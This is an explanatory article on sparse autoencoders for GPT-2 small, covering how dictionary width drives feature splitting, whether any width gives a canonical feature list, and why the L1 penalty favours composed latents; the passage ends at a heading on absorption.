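# Feature splitting, meta-autoencoders and the search for a canonical feature list in GPT-2 small

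## What are the eight dictionaries, and what would make a feature list canonical?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a larger network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can follow, use SAEs to look for the properties of a text that a language model represents while processing it. They must choose the dictionary's size before training, and different sizes give different dictionaries. In 2024 Joseph Bloom released eight SAEs for the same layer of the language model GPT-2 small, trained with the same settings but with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared them to find out whether any dictionary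 size yields a canonical list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and free of divisible entries.

### Why neurons do not serve as units

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream. Each of the model's 12 layers, or blocks, reads this vector and adds to it. The vector at a given point is called the activation there. GPT-2 small is a weak model, but interpretability researchers have studied it so much that *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) calls it a "prototypical object of study".

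Neurons are the obvious units of a neural network, and researchers tried those first. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, so an analyst learns little from knowing that one is active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

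A likely cause is superposition. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons if only a few properties are present at once and each has its own combination of neurons, which corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Bricken and colleagues also tried to train models without superposition, by allowing very few neurons to be active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. Their explanation uses a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the model gets that case right and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives better predictions, so training favours it. This left researchers with the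 option of searching the trained network's activations for the directions.

### How an SAE works

Take an activation $x$, a vector of 768 numbers. The encoder of an SAE computes one number for each dictionary entry, and the decoder adds up the entries' directions in those amounts:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

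ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most entries contribute nothing to a given token. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of entry $i$, the vector that this entry adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it is active. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared distance keeps the reconstruction close to the activation. The sum, known as the L1 penalty, discourages feature activity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Bricken and colleagues fix every decoder direction at length one, because otherwise training could halve all the feature activations and double the lengths of the directions, which would halve the penalty without any gain in sparsity.

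Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of active entries, but training relies on gradients and a count has no useful gradient, so the L1 penalty is used instead. Leask and colleagues note that the L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of entries that should be active, which makes the reconstruction worse. An SAE could therefore have a direction for everything in the model and still reconstruct imperfectly.

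A latent is a dictionary entry, with its encoder and its decoder direction. A feature is a property that the model represents. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which assumes that latents are features before SAE research has settled whether they are. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), distinguishes the two terms for this reason. It also distinguishes the width of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses, from the unknown number of features in the model.

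### How researchers measure and compare SAEs

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The mean squared error (MSE) measures how far the reconstruction is from the activation, and its size depends on the model and the layer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) divides the MSE by the error of always predicting the mean activation, which makes values comparable across models. The MSE values for Bloom's eight SAEs are not normalized this way, so they can be compared only with one another.

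A small error may still destroy something that the model needs. To check, a researcher runs GPT-2 small with the reconstruction in place of the true activation and measures how well it predicts the next token. The result goes on a scale from 0, for a model whose activation at this point the researcher has deleted, to 1, for the intact model:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

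Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of prediction error. The intact model has a loss of about 3.3, and setting the activation to zero raises it to 11.28 in Bloom's runs. A score of 0.98 therefore corresponds to a loss of roughly 3.5, and 0.915 to roughly 4.0, so a model can predict considerably worse even with a score above 0.9. Bloom warns in *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders* that the score makes residual stream SAEs look better than they are, because setting the activation to zero removes everything the earlier blocks have computed and is therefore a very harsh baseline. Replacing the activation with its average (mean ablation) does less damage and so gives a stricter score.

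Comparing two dictionaries also requires a way to match their latents. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, with a typical cosine of about 0.04 in size, so a value such as 0.7 does not arise by chance. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024) gives the example of two latents, one in the SAE with 1,536 entries and one in the SAE with 768, that have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and both activate strongly on the word "with".

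The comparison uses decoder directions because a latent's decoder direction determines its effect on the rest of the model, whereas its encoder weights must both detect a property and limit interference from other latents. Bricken and colleagues instead compared the tokens on which latents fire. The two measures agree well on pairs with similarity above 0.5 (R² = 0.87), and the decoder comparison takes much less computation. The agreement is less certain for weakly similar pairs.

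### The width series

Early in 2024, Bloom had published SAEs for all twelve residual-stream positions in GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 latents. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes them as the de facto reference release for this model. For the width series, Bloom used only one position and varied the dictionary size. The method was otherwise identical, according to the model card, *Feature Splitting SAEs*.

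Bloom's training log, *Jbloom's workspace*, gives the settings of all eight runs. The SAEs take their activations from the input to block 8. Blocks count from zero, so eight of the twelve have already added to the stream by then. Leask and colleagues say they followed Gao and colleagues in the choice of layer 8. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer near the end of the network, one that should hold many features without being specialised for predicting the next token. (They place layer 8 three quarters of the way through, which fits the output of the block. Its input is two thirds of the way.)

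The training text came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in passages of up to 128 tokens. Each of the eight SAEs trained on 300 million tokens in batches of 4,096, or about 73,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.0004, an L1 coefficient of 0.00008 and a random seed of 42. The narrowest took just under two hours to train and the widest just over seven. Widths double from 768, or one latent per dimension of the residual stream, to 98,304, or 128 per dimension. The SAEs are named for their widths, from GPT2-768 to GPT2-98304. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents, still lists the series on its *GPT2-Small* page.

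Bloom's method uses ghost gradients to reduce the number of dead latents, which never fire and so waste capacity. Once a latent has been silent for 5,000 steps, this extra loss term pushes it towards whatever the SAE still fails to reconstruct. Shortly after the earlier release, someone told Bloom about an error in the code for this term. Bloom looked into it and judged that the SAEs in that release "were still quite good". The log for the width series records that ghost gradients were on, but not which version of the code was used.

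In the figures that Leask and colleagues report, reconstruction improves at every step:

| SAE | L0 | MSE | Fall in MSE from previous width | Loss recovered, zero ablation | Loss recovered, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| GPT2-1536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.50 | 0.942 | 0.915 |
| GPT2-3072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.33 | 0.955 | 0.937 |
| GPT2-6144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.26 | 0.965 | 0.949 |
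| GPT2-12288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.18 | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| GPT2-24576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.13 | 0.975 | 0.963 |
| GPT2-49152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.12 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
| GPT2-98304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.07 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

The falls in MSE are calculated from the more precise values that Bussmann and Leask published, so they can differ by 0.01 from what the rounded column gives. They shrink with every doubling, even though each doubling adds twice as many latents as the one before. The first adds 768 latents and lowers the error by 0.50, while the last adds 49,152 and lowers it by 0.07, nearly 500 times less per latent. The error is still falling at 98,304 latents, and what remains could come from missing directions, activations that the L1 penalty has pushed down, or an encoder too simple to work out the right activations. The shrinking falls therefore don't show that the dictionaries are running out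 of features to find.

L0 also changes along the series, drifting from 35 to 44 because Bloom kept the L1 coefficient fixed. Since more active latents allow a better reconstruction at any width, some of the early improvement may come from lower sparsity. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post argued that MSE and L0 are generally best judged together, as a frontier, because either one alone is easy to misread. The table contains two pairs of SAEs with matching L0. GPT2-12288 and GPT2-98304 both have 43.9 active latents per token, and the wider one has 21 percent less error. GPT2-3072 and GPT2-49152 both have 42.4, and the wider one has 36 percent less error. So width does improve reconstruction by itself, at least from 3,072 latents upwards. The two narrowest SAEs have no match in L0, and the largest fall in error in the table, from 2.72 to 2.22, is the one most confounded by sparsity.

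In Bloom's log, with the coefficient fixed, the L1 penalty makes up 34 percent of the final training loss for GPT2-768 and 55 percent for GPT2-98304. The share rises because the reconstruction term shrank a great deal between these widths and the penalty only slightly. Sparser descriptions can therefore lower the loss by a larger fraction in a wide SAE in this series than in a narrow one. Each latent also gets less training in a wider SAE. Every run used 300 million tokens, over which the average latent was active roughly 14 million times in GPT2-768 and about 134,000 times in GPT2-98304.

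The published settings also don't fully determine how sparse an SAE turns out. Bloom's earlier SAE for layer 8 has the same width, L1 coefficient and number of training tokens as GPT2-24576, but Bloom's table for that release gives it an L0 of 65, compared with 43 for GPT2-24576 in the width series. The gap may come from the correction to the ghost-gradient code or from a difference in how the two figures were computed.

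### Three conditions for a canonical list

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic.

A list is unique if no other list does the job equally well, ignoring the order of the entries, which is arbitrary. A second SAE, trained from another random seed for instance, would count against uniqueness if it reconstructed as well as the first but its latents had no counterparts in the first. All eight runs in the width series share one seed, so the series alone cannot show how much of the difference between two dictionaries is due to width and how much to chance.

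Completeness requires the list to include every feature that the model represents at this point. A single latent can show that a dictionary is incomplete, if adding it supplies information that the dictionary could not reconstruct. Completeness is harder to confirm, because a dictionary may lack features that we didn't test for.

In an atomic list, no unit can be divided into simpler meaningful parts. A single clear meaning is not enough, since a latent for blue squares has one but still divides into blue and square. A latent would be evidence against atomicity if its direction were close to the sum of a few other latents' directions, each with its own meaning. The sum must have few terms, and each must be meaningful, because any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways.

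Mathematicians have proved that sparse dictionaries are unique under certain conditions. In the notation of *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), suppose that activations arise from an atomic dictionary with $M$ entries, of which $K$ describe any one input. If the data are rich enough, this is the only dictionary with exactly $M$ entries and exactly $K$ in use per input. The dictionary is therefore unique only for a given $M$ and $K$. Across the width series, $M$ varies 128-fold and $K$ is not held fixed, and nobody knows the right value of either for GPT-2 small.

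For noisy activations to have only one sparse description, the dictionary must also meet a condition such as having no two directions that are too similar. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it "poorly understood" whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet such a condition. Wide dictionaries are more doubtful because of feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one broad latent with several finer ones whose directions lie close together. Uniqueness also depends on the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together, and it concludes that an SAE does not reveal "the" unique feature basis.

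### The hope of "true features"

The idea that SAEs might nevertheless find a canonical list goes back to their first use on language models. An early forum post, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, described the aim as learning "all the atomic features that make up all model behavior", from which one could then pick the desired ones, such as honesty.

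Bricken and colleagues stated the best-known version of this hope. They had trained their own series of dictionaries, with 512 to 131,072 entries, on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and had seen latents split as the dictionaries grew. They conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that a dictionary of unlimited size would return. In this picture, the "true features" form clusters of similar features, and a dictionary too small to include every member of a cluster covers the cluster with one broader latent. The choice of width would then matter less than it seems, because every dictionary would describe the same underlying set at a different resolution. They took no position on whether a model is in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

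Toy problems with known features give this conjecture mixed support. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on an artificial task that limits the number of meaningful features, then widened the dictionary from half the number of neurons to 16 times that number. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or somewhat more, the feature count levelled off, which is consistent with the conjecture. With a coefficient of 0.01, the count kept growing at every width tested, which the paper attributes to splitting. With a coefficient of 10, the penalty suppressed the features entirely. Whether widening converges may therefore depend on the strength of the penalty. These coefficients do not carry over to GPT-2 small, because its activations have a different scale, and Bloom's eight runs used only one value.

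*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports more discouraging results. Plascencia fitted 200 SAEs to synthetic data with a known dictionary, in which some features occur only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the SAEs recovered the full dictionary. The learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true feature, below the 0.95 required to count as recovery, and about ten times too many latents were active. The runs covered only ten of the 165 combinations of settings in the planned experiment, so other settings may do better. Still, these results are a reason not to read the MSE column above as a measure of how many features an SAE has found.

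Nobody has the true dictionary for GPT-2 small, so the conjecture can be tested only through what it implies about SAEs of neighbouring widths. If it holds for this model, latents should stop splitting at some width, a wider SAE should add nothing new, and the remaining latents should not decompose into simpler ones.

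## What happens to a concept as the dictionary gets wider?

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term feature splitting in 2023 to describe how a wider SAE replaces one broad latent with several finer ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for question marks, periods and commas. The paper distinguishes splitting from absorption, in which the broad latent remains but doesn't activate in some cases where a more specialised latent does.

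### The base64 example

Bricken and colleagues' main example is base64, a format that encodes data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their 512-entry dictionary has one base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of such strings. The 4,096-entry dictionary has three, and the 16,384-entry dictionary has many more.

One of the three latents fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two promote nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a non-digit normally comes next. It was not obvious what the third latent responded to. The first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The researchers then decoded the strings on which each latent fires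 most strongly and found ordinary text only in the third latent's examples. Nobody was looking for a latent of this kind, which is some reason to think that the finer latents are more than arbitrary pieces of the broad one.

Finer latents also had narrower effects on the model's predictions. A latent in the smallest dictionary fires on "the" in mathematical prose and promotes general mathematical words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A finer latent fires on "the" in machine-learning text and promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

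Bricken and colleagues traced which latents came from which by linking latents from different dictionaries if they fired on similar tokens. Latents can merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so the links did not form a tree. This complicates the idea that a small dictionary summarises a large one, because some fine latents belong partly to one broad latent and partly to another.

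Other splits are harder to make sense of. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a case in GPT-2 small where the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name. One relevant property is which of the two names comes first. This property has only two values, but it is spread over at least ten latents, which fire on small and mostly separate sets of prompts with no recognisable theme. The survey found no study showing that these latents have different effects on the model. Without that evidence, the latents could reflect separate real distinctions or one distinction that the SAE has split arbitrarily.

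### Calendar words in the width series

Weekdays, months and years are convenient for following a concept through Bloom's width series because we can easily check which latents fire on these words. GPT2-768 has a single weekday latent, which fires strongly on all seven days. GPT2-98304 has ten weekday latents. Seven are single-day latents, meaning that each one fires most strongly on the same day's name in all 20 of its top-activating text samples. The other three fire on all days.

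The usual way to plot such a family is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the points along two of these directions shows their 768-dimensional arrangement in two dimensions. For weekdays, the points are decoder directions and the two components come from the single-day latents. In the plot, single-day latents for the same day lie close together even when they come from SAEs of different widths. The one weekday latent of GPT2-768 lies near the mean of all the weekday latents.

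One would expect the latent to lie at the mean of the seven day directions, because if they are equally common and the latent adds the same vector each time, the mean gives the smallest squared error. This position also fits Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that a small dictionary covers a cluster of similar features with one broader latent. But the plot shows only two dimensions, so the latent could be near the middle of it and still differ from the mean in the other 766. The fact that the latent fires on all seven days is stronger evidence than its position in the plot.

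The three all-day latents in GPT2-98304 fit the conjecture less well. A dictionary with a latent for every day should no longer need a broad latent to stand in for them, but this one has three broad latents, while the narrowest dictionary has one. Either the broad latents carry information that the single-day latents leave out, or the SAE represents the same information twice. The counts alone don't show which is true. Anyone using this dictionary as a list of features would have to decide whether "weekday" and "Monday" both belong on it.

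The single-day latents look more stable. Bussmann and Leask report that GPT2-49152 already has latents for the individual days, so their number seems to have stayed at seven after the last doubling. Months split much like weekdays, with one latent in the smallest SAE and many specific latents of roughly equal importance in the wider ones.

Years are different. Only the largest SAEs have more than a few latents for single years between 1950 and 2020. Most year latents fire on a range of years, or on other patterns such as the beginnings and ends of decades. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found something similar in SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model. Some latents there fire on years that share a last digit, while others carry information about the decade. A combination of these latents identifies a year, although none of them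 stands for that year alone.

PCA on the single-year latents of GPT-2 small separates only a few years of the 21st century and none of the 20th. When the analysis also includes latents that cover several years, the years appear in order around the plot. The angle corresponds to the date, and the distance from the centre corresponds to how specific the latent is. Latents for single recent years lie on the outside, and latents for groups of years lie further in. Latents not directly about calendar years lie nearest the centre, and even these tend to line up by historical period. For example, a latent for Saddam Hussein comes before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which come before one for Donald Trump.

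No single latent matches this timeline, and neither does any principal component of the decoder as a whole. If GPT-2 small represents historical time this way, the dictionary contains the timeline only in how its latents are arranged. A list of the latents would then be incomplete, and inspecting them individually could not reveal the omission.

The evidence for the timeline is only suggestive, though. The labelled points are a sample of the latents that a person could date by hand, and the order has mistakes. For example, "medieval" and "fascism" appear at about the same time, with "knight" considerably earlier. The plots also use only decoder directions, so they do not test whether the model uses the timeline. A clustering algorithm found the group of single-year latents without help, but it missed the weekdays and months, and the components of most of its clusters had no clear meaning.

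### Alternatives or coordinates?

A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post pointed out that the finer latents could relate to one another in two ways. They could be alternatives, with normally only one applying to each token, in which case a wider dictionary gives a finer classification. Or they could be corners of a shared space, as red, green and blue are for colour, with most tokens activating a mixture. The latents would then work as coordinates, and another set of corners might describe the space just as well.

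The commenter expected a single weekday latent to split first into three latents that act as coordinates and span a plane, and then into seven alternatives, one for each day. Bussmann and Leask replied that this was not quite what they saw. Their plot showed three latents besides the seven, but these were multi-day latents. Bussmann and Leask gave no counts for the intermediate widths.

How often two latents are active on the same token should help to tell the two cases apart. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured this in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (2024), using the seven SAEs from GPT2-768 to GPT2-49152. To reduce noise, they counted a latent as active only if its activation was above 1.5. If two latents were independent, and active on fractions $p_i$ and $p_j$ of all tokens, they would be active together on a fraction $p_i p_j$. Many pairs are active together less often than this and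 some more often, and the pairs that are active together more often become rarer as the width increases.

A few latents are active on very many tokens and therefore co-occur with almost everything. To correct for this, Clarke and colleagues scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of tokens on which the two latents are active. The score is 1 if they always fire together and 0 if they never do. Clarke and colleagues then built a graph with latents as points and scores as links, and deleted the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 latents. Most latents ended up with no links. The remaining groups were the clusters. Wider SAEs have smaller clusters, and a smaller share of their latents belongs to a cluster.

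Co-occurrence falls partly because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of active pairs. The number of latents active above the threshold levels off at around 30 per token, or 435 pairs, but GPT2-49152 has about 4,100 times as many possible pairs as GPT2-768. The average pair therefore has to co-occur far less often, whatever the latents mean. The comparison with $p_i p_j$ accounts for this and is better evidence that latents become more independent. Cluster sizes are harder to compare across widths, because the cut-off for weak links is set to keep the largest group within 200 latents.

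The Jaccard score also understates the link between a broad latent and a narrower one that fires only when the broad one does, a relation that matters for splitting. Suppose one latent fires on every day of the week, another fires only on Mondays, and all days are equally common. Their Jaccard similarity is only 1/7 (about 0.14), so the link between them may not survive the cut-off. An SAE could contain many such pairs and still appear to consist mostly of isolated latents. The method is better suited to finding latents of similar frequency that fire together.

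In some of the clusters it found, the latents look like alternatives, and in others they look like coordinates. One cluster at layer 8 separates uses of the word "how". Its extremes are questions ("how did you guys meet?"), degree ("just how difficult this issue is") and manner ("how doctors can ethically"). A single latent dominates for each of the first two, and a pair of latents for manner. Between the extremes, several latents are active together, as in "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the mixture may occur because the model is uncertain about the meaning. If so, the latents are alternatives that overlap when the text does not make clear which one applies.

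The other example comes from GPT2-24576, where a cluster of five latents fires inside shortened web addresses, on the random-looking characters after the slash. One latent mostly marks lower-case letters, and the others cover different stretches of the string. Together, their activations distinguish adjacent characters in strings of about ten. No single latent stands for "third character", so position can only be inferred from the combination. Clarke and colleagues did not measure how accurate that inference is. They also note that a wider SAE might have room for one latent per position, in which case the combination would result from the dictionary being narrow and would not show how GPT-2 small represents position.

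A cluster from layer 0, outside the width series, shows that a latent can be misleading when viewed alone. GPT-2's tokenizer has different tokens for "Monday" with and without a space in front. Seven latents in the cluster each fire on one day of the week, and an eighth fires alongside that day's latent when the space is missing. Viewed alone, the eighth looks like a second latent for Tuesday. The three all-day latents in GPT2-98304 might also modify the single-day ones, but this is a guess because the calendar counts do not show when they fire together.

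### The weekday circle

Latents can have related directions even if they never fire together. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued that some features need more than one dimension. Their best-known example is the days of the week.

Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet one of two conditions. The parts may be statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, as latitude and longitude roughly are for place names. Or the feature may be a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers computed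 a score for each condition and looked for groups of latents that are far from meeting either.

Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 small with Bloom's earlier SAE for layer 7. They sorted the decoder directions into 1,000 clusters by angle, rebuilt the activations from the latents of one cluster at a time, and applied PCA to the result. In the weekday cluster, the first component is roughly the strength of the activation. The second and third place the seven days in calendar order around a circle. The months also form a circle, as do the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all the clusters by irreducibility, using a combination of two scores, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. With another way of combining the scores, weekdays and years stayed near the top but months dropped to 105th.

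Seven unrelated features would normally have seven directions at nearly right angles to one another, but the weekday circle fits into a plane, or into three dimensions if strength is counted. The commenter's two possibilities are therefore compatible, because weekday latents can fire only one at a time and still span a small subspace together.

Whether such a subspace has a canonical set of latents depends on whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data spread evenly around a circle. With ten latents, the directions spread out around the circle, and no set of directions was a more natural choice than the others. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that an SAE can keep lowering its loss on such a circle by cutting it into dozens of arcs,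 though they leave open whether SAEs do this on real models. Seven latents would be one possible division among many if the weekday circle were continuous in this way, but seven is a natural place for splitting to stop if the model has only seven separate states.

The evidence favours seven separate states. In GPT-2 small, Engels and colleagues found the days at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. They saw signs of continuity in the larger model Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, examined this effect more closely, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway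 to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle and left the space between the days mostly empty. Gupta and colleagues also studied Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, but not GPT-2 small.

It is also unclear whether GPT-2 small uses the circle for anything. Engels and colleagues showed by intervention that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use theirs to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, and guessing would get 7 right on average, so it had no ability that an intervention could disrupt.

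The circle also affects how to compare dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can represent a curved structure. It can capture the structure with a small fixed group of latents that fire together, or tile it with latents for separate regions. Their SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B fell in between, with latents selective for each weekday but more latents per structure than its dimensions require. They then tried to sort latents for weekdays, colours and temperatures into the right groups. Comparing which latents fire together worked well, but comparing decoder directions by cosine similarity did not. The test covered only three latents per group, and Engels and colleagues found the weekdays of GPT-2 small by decoder angle. Still, two latents can belong to the same structure without pointing in similar directions, so a latent from a wide SAE with no close match in a narrower one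 may be part of something the narrower SAE already covers.

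## Why does training favour finer and combined latents?

The splits in Bloom's width series could come from how GPT-2 small represents text, from the loss function that trains an SAE, or from both. Arithmetic and small artificial datasets are enough to show that the loss function plays a large part. An SAE with spare latents can lower its loss by giving combinations of properties their own latents, whether or not the model treats those combinations as units.

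### The cost of a blue square

Suppose a network represents one of three colours and one of three shapes for every input. Each of these six properties has its own unit-length direction, at right angles to the others. An SAE with six latents can have one latent for each property. A blue square then activates the "blue" and "square" latents with a strength of 1 each, so the L1 penalty applies to a total activation of 2.

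An SAE with nine latents can instead have a composed latent for every combination, such as "blue square". The sum of the blue and square directions has length √2. Since a decoder direction has length one, the composed latent must activate with a strength of √2 to produce the same vector:

$$v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The reconstruction is the same, but L0 has fallen from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty has fallen by 29 percent, from 2 to about 1.41. The composed dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty even if colour and shape are entirely independent.

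With $k$ properties at right angles, combining them lowers the L1 penalty from $k$ to $\sqrt{k}$, so the reduction grows with the number of properties. The reduction is smaller when the directions overlap. If the blue and square directions had a cosine similarity of 0.5, the penalty for the composed latent would be 1.73. The L1 penalty also shrinks activations, which affects one latent in the composed dictionary instead of two. As a result, at the settings that minimise the loss, the composed dictionary also has the smaller reconstruction error.

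The disadvantage of composing is that it takes more latents. Ten colours and ten shapes need only 20 separate latents, but covering every combination takes 100 composed ones. A narrow SAE has too few latents for this, so composition should become more common as SAEs get wider, even though the model stays the same.

### Toy networks with known features

Demian Till had argued that the L1 penalty would push SAEs towards common combinations of features, and Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Their data had two pairs of features, x₁ and x₂, and y₁ and y₂, and every input contained one feature from each pair. A small network compressed the inputs into two hidden dimensions, with x₁ and x₂ at opposite ends of one axis and y₁ and y₂ at opposite ends of the other. The researchers trained SAEs on the hidden activations,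 using five learning rates and five L1 coefficients. Most decoder directions ended up on the diagonals, halfway between an x feature and a y feature, so each represented a combination of the two.

The first version of this experiment shows little because the two features in an input always had the same strength, so every data point lay on a diagonal. A commenter on Anders and colleagues' post pointed out that this made the diagonals the natural features of the data, and Anders agreed. In the second version, the strengths varied independently and the data filled a whole square, yet the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly.

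The L1 penalty can explain the second result, but L0 cannot, because a point in the square usually needs two active latents whether the latents lie on the axes or the diagonals. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the activations add up to 1 on average for latents on the axes and 0.94 for latents on the diagonals. This 6 percent reduction was apparently enough for training to favour the diagonals.

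Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75 percent of inputs contained a single feature. More SAEs now found the true features, but some still learned pairs, with no clear trend across settings. They attribute this to the penalty too, which seems wrong. If the network still stores the features at right angles, the same calculation gives an average penalty of 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the SAEs that learned pairs missed the lower-penalty solution. In a comment about the first version, Till suspected that training gets stuck in such a small space.

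The set-up also favours composition, because two pairs of features give only four combinations. That equals the number of features, so the SAE needs no extra latents to represent the combinations. With larger sets, combinations far outnumber features and each combination becomes rarer. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to find the true features in that case.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) give a more general argument in *Interpretability as Compression*. Take two properties, A and B, that are each either present or absent. With one latent for each, the average number of active latents is $p_A + p_B$, the sum of their frequencies. Now add a latent for "A and B", and let the other two fire only when their property occurs alone. At most one latent is active at a time, and the average becomes

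$$L_0 = (p_A - p_{AB}) + (p_B - p_{AB}) + p_{AB} = p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the frequency with which both occur. The reconstruction is unchanged. A third latent therefore lowers L0 whenever A and B ever occur together, and by exactly the frequency with which they do. If each is present in a tenth of inputs, independently of the other, L0 falls from 0.20 to 0.19. If half of A's occurrences coincide with B, it falls to 0.15.

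A standard encoder can implement this. The latent for A alone needs a negative weight on B, the latent for B alone needs a negative weight on A, and the latent for both needs a threshold that neither property reaches by itself. Ayonrinde and colleagues regard much of this splitting as undesirable and would count the bits needed to transmit an explanation. The third latent reduces that number only if A and B are sufficiently correlated.

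*Broken Latents* describes an SAE with eight latents trained on data with four independent features, each present in a fifth of inputs. The SAE learned all four features. Of the other four latents, two died, one duplicated a feature, and one represented two of the features together. The latents for those two features then stopped firing when both were present. Training produced the predicted kind of latent even though the features were independent, but for only one of the six possible pairs. The argument from sparsity describes which latents would lower the loss, but gradient descent may find only some of them.

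Composed latents compete for spare capacity with latents for features that the dictionary still lacks. In a simple model by Michaud and colleagues, a feature adds 1 to the loss each time it appears without a latent and $\lambda$ each time it appears with one. A new latent for a feature of frequency $p$ then lowers the loss by $p(1 - \lambda)$. Using the blue-square arithmetic, a composed latent for a pair of frequency $q$ lowers it by $0.59\,\lambda q$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the composed latent lowers the loss more if the pair is more than about 15 times as common as the missing feature. Frequencies in text differ by much more than that. A wide dictionary could therefore contain many combinations of common properties and still lack rare properties, as Till expected.

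### Absorption

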